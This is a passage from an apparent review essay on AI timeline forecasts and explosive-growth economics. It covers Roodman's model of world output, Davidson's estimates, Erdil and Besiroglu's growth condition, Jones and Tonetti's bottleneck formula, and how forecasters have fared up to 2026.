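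Business leaders expect even less in the near term. *Firm Data on AI* covers a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They predict that AI will raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years, and more than 80% report no effect on employment or productivity so far. Executives know their own plans better than they know what AI will be able to do, so the survey is weak evidence about the 2030s and beyond.

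### How the forecasters have done

Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI's progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters on one panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

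The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast was much better than the researchers' 2054, though still slow. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, but a reader disputes whether the answers support that summary.

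Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their mistakes about capabilities are a reason to distrust their late dates for powerful AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust the superforecasters' 3% probability of explosive growth, which depends on a still untested link between AI and output.

### Forecasts in late 2026

By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Forecasters who follow AI research closely have since moved their forecasts much earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using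 AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks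 will arrive before 2028.

The update depends heavily on METR's figure, which covers one company and which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Some of the update's simpler projections instead extend other trends, such as how much faster staff say AI makes their work, and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But Lifland and colleagues note that staff can overestimate how much AI helps them. The group also published quickly and warns of possible modeling errors.

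Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a roundup that also covers many skeptics.

Of these events, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is the closest match to Karnofsky's PASTA. The AI Futures forecasters give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while Karnofsky in 2021 gave "more than 10%" by 2036. The other events are narrower. An Automated Coder would do only part of a researcher's job, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could transform AI development while biology and engineering still depended on people.

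## Estimates from economic history and growth theory

To get from a forecast of AI capabilities to a forecast of economic growth, Karnofsky drew on Roodman's projection of world output and on Davidson's second report, which examined whether economic theory gives any reason to believe that projection.

### Ten thousand years of output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts in 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. Gross world product was then $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 it had doubled between 15 and 16 times, to $73.6 trillion. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, but the latest took 19.

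Roodman's explanation is that people can reinvest output in everything that produces it: workers, machines, skills and technology. Technology has a special role because any number of people can use the same idea at once. His example starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. If a generation doubles every input except technology, output doubles, as it would if someone built a second copy of the economy. If it doubles technology too, output doubles again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

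An economy like this grows faster the larger it gets, and in the model its output reaches infinity on a definite date. To estimate the date, Roodman added random shocks, which represent events such as the Black Death, and simulated 10,000 futures from 2019. In the median future, output reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The technical paper, Roodman (2026), has the same median. Under the model, the chance of no explosion was 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

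Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could spike or plunge, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output in his model took off and then crashed. He also cites a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population. Apparently as a joke, they predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

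In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) gives 2043 as the model's median for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Karnofsky's "2043–2065" therefore runs from the median to the upper end of that range. It covers only 40% of the model's probability, and another 50% falls before 2043.

### How far to trust the curve

Output figures for dates as early as 5000 BCE are rough reconstructions. This uncertainty barely affects the date Roodman's model projects. When he moved all his data points to the tops and bottoms of their plausible ranges, the median changed by less than five years. But the uncertainty does affect how much the data support his model. Davidson thinks growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would suggest a single acceleration around the Industrial Revolution instead of a continuous one.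 Roodman's own test also suggests this, because output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded the 90th percentile of what his model projected from earlier data each time.

A single past acceleration would be a much weaker reason to expect another. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed Davidson's draft, makes a related point about the size of organisms in *Comments on GWP Growth*. Organisms stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew ever faster up to the dinosaurs. Extending that curve would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon.

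The model also treats each period's shocks as independent of the last. It therefore treats the slow growth since 1990 as chance and assumes it should end at once. Its median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, about twice the rate of the previous two decades. Davidson built an alternative that starts from the actual growth rate. In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. His model draws future changes at random from these past changes, with more weight on recent data. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

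A simplified version, without the randomness, starts at 3% and raises the growth rate by 40% at every doubling:

| Growth rate | Years for output to double | Total years so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 23.4 | 23 |
| 4.2% | 16.8 | 40 |
| 5.9% | 12.1 | 52 |
| 8.2% | 8.8 | 61 |
| 11.5% | 6.4 | 68 |
| 16.1% | 4.6 | 72 |
| 22.6% | 3.4 | 76 |
| 31.6% | Explosive growth | |

More than half the wait comes before growth reaches 6%. If growth started at Roodman's 7%, the wait under the same rule would be only 30 years. Most of the gap between the two medians therefore comes from the starting growth rate rather than from disagreement about how growth accelerates.

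Neither model accounts for falling birth rates, which are the most serious objection to both. Both assume that the old feedback still works, in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas. But since about 1880, people in rich countries have had fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer led to more people, and output per person in the United States has grown steadily at about 1.8% a year since then. Davidson concludes that nobody should trust these curves by default.

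### How AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson's main argument is that AI could take over the role population used to play. If AI systems could do any job a person can, companies could spend their output on more AI workers, so labor would again grow with output. More AI workers would have more ideas, which would raise output and pay for still more AI workers.

This depends on population having driven the earlier acceleration. As evidence, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from each other 10,000 years ago. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their starting populations. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 120. But the regions differed in other ways too. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

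A common reply is that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show what it would take for this to stop the acceleration. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is technology and K is everything that people can build by investing, including AI workers. The exponent β measures how much output rises when K does. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if β + r is greater than 1.

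For the US economy, r is about 0.32. Without AI workers, K consists only of things like machines and buildings, and β is around 0.4. That makes r + β about 0.7, so growth does not accelerate. If AI can replace workers, doubling K means copying the whole economy, so β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Even if shortages of land or energy lowered β to 0.7, the sum would be about 1.02, just enough for growth to accelerate.

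Erdil and Besiroglu also find that growth could exceed 30% without new technology if AI workers are cheap enough. At 2023 chip prices and Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, they put the cost of a human-equivalent AI worker at $15,000. Explosive growth then requires people to save about 20% of their income, an ordinary rate. The result no longer holds at those prices if the brain performs ten times as much computation. The calculation also excludes the cost of robots.

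### Davidson's odds and Cotra's definition

In his shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson estimates a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to drive explosive growth by 2100, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying the two gives his headline figure of more than 10%.

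That figure is a lower bound. Davidson's central estimate, in Appendix G of the full report, is about a 30% chance of explosive growth lasting more than ten years. He puts the chance of a "virtual worker", AI that can do any job a top human could do remotely, at 45% by 2080. He then gives an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it, for a combined 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth without such AI raises the total to about 28%. Davidson writes that on a different day his answer might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it already includes the chance that the AI never arrives.

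Davidson gives Cotra's framework 70% of the weight in his 45% estimate, so the estimate is not an independent check on when AI will arrive. Their conclusions still conflict, because Cotra gives an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which under her growth-based definition means growth of 20–30% a year, while Davidson gives a 30% chance of explosive growth.

The slightly lower growth threshold explains little of this gap. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a model with human-level abilities, but she did not test whether growth would follow. In his summary, Davidson describes her 80% in one place as the chance of transformative AI and in another as the chance of human-level AI, and only the second description fits her calculation. Her figure for 2080 is 70%, which multiplied by Davidson's 60% gives a 42% chance of explosive growth. The rest of the difference comes from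 his greater doubt that human-level AI will arrive.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires only a qualitatively different future, so his two-thirds probability by 2100 is not a forecast of explosive growth either. If Davidson's 60% is right, Karnofsky's estimate implies about a 40% chance of explosive growth.

Korinek describes a scenario that would satisfy Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI but might never satisfy Cotra's. Humans and AIs live on two islands that trade with each other. The AIs' technology doubles every year, and they sell the humans impressive services in exchange for oil. But those services are a small part of what humans consume, and the price of energy keeps rising, so human GDP grows only modestly. GDP counts what humans consume and invest, while most of what an AI uses is only an intermediate cost. Korinek considers this one of his central scenarios.

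### The argument over bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones, who also reviewed Davidson's report, thought 30% growth "very unlikely". In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he objects to the argument that because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. The tenfold figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of ancient growth, but the increase was about three percentage points regardless, and nothing in history resembles the increase of nearly thirty points that 30% growth would require. Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. His reply is a good answer to the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it gives little reason to think such growth is likely.

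Jones's main concern is bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent. When people get very good at producing something, its price falls, and they spend their money on things that are still hard to produce. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster. An AI scientist that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would still have to wait for one to be built.

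Davidson answers that output could rise a great deal before bottlenecks limited it. If everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, world output would be about a hundred times larger, even without new kinds of products. Jones responds that poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that he has seen no argument for how AI would fix this.

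They also disagree about a specific calculation. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, Jones estimates that income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson estimates that output would quadruple. A formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, shows why. If AI does a share s of the economy's work without limit and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

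(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential, and the hardest ones hold back the rest.

| Share done by AI | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

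Davidson used 0.67, and Benjamin Jones's answer implies a value just under 0.4. But even a fourfold gain would sustain 30% growth for only about five years. Davidson's standard is more than ten years, which requires output to rise about 14-fold. With σ at 0.5, AI would have to do over 90% of the work to achieve that. Benjamin Jones accepts that 30% growth would be more plausible if it lasted only about a decade.

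Erdil and Besiroglu prefer higher values of σ, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily machines replace workers in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and point out that the economy-wide figure differs from the one for tasks, because firms can move a task from people to machines. This favors the lower values. But the formula leaves displaced workers idle. When Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks, automating 90% of the work with σ at 0.5 raises output a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

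Jones and Tonetti then project growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines improve at the rate typical of US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and output becomes infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti built its history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in which years, a method they call "heroic".

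Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links of this kind. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that growth in the paper's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will happen sooner than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. Faster progress at tasks AI already does would not be enough for growth that fast. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

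Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at "about even". They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it. During the Industrial Revolution, for example, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the ban. They also consider whether automation might happen too slowly for explosive growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output would mean growth of only 12% a year if spread over 80 years, but 30% if spread over 35. They doubt that full automation would take longer than 30 to 40 years once AI begins to affect growth. Their work received funding from Open Philanthropy, so it is not a fully independent check on Davidson's.

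### The economy since 2021

World output rebounded from the pandemic in 2021 and then grew 3% to 4% a year through 2025, about half the rate Roodman's model projected for 2020. Growth did not speed up over those years, which it would have done if Davidson's feedback loop had begun.

Even very large gains in programming would barely raise GDP. Jones and Tonetti note that many people expect software to be among the first industries that AI largely automates, but it makes up only about 2% of US GDP. By their formula, unlimited productivity at everything software does today would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3.

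In 2021, Davidson thought explosive growth was unlikely within 20 years, partly because of tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who had looked for early signs of it in US data up to 2014. Five of the seven tests showed no movement toward explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Ordinary growth since 2021 is therefore much stronger evidence against Roodman's curve than against Davidson's forecast. It is also weak evidence about whether machines will eventually take over every task, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, growth looks the same for 75 years whether they do or not.

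Davidson thought the first sign might instead be rapid growth in machine learning itself, while the field was still too small to affect the wider economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, which passed $100 billion in July 2026, fits that description. It is still less than a thousandth of world output and would have to double about seven more times to reach a tenth of it.
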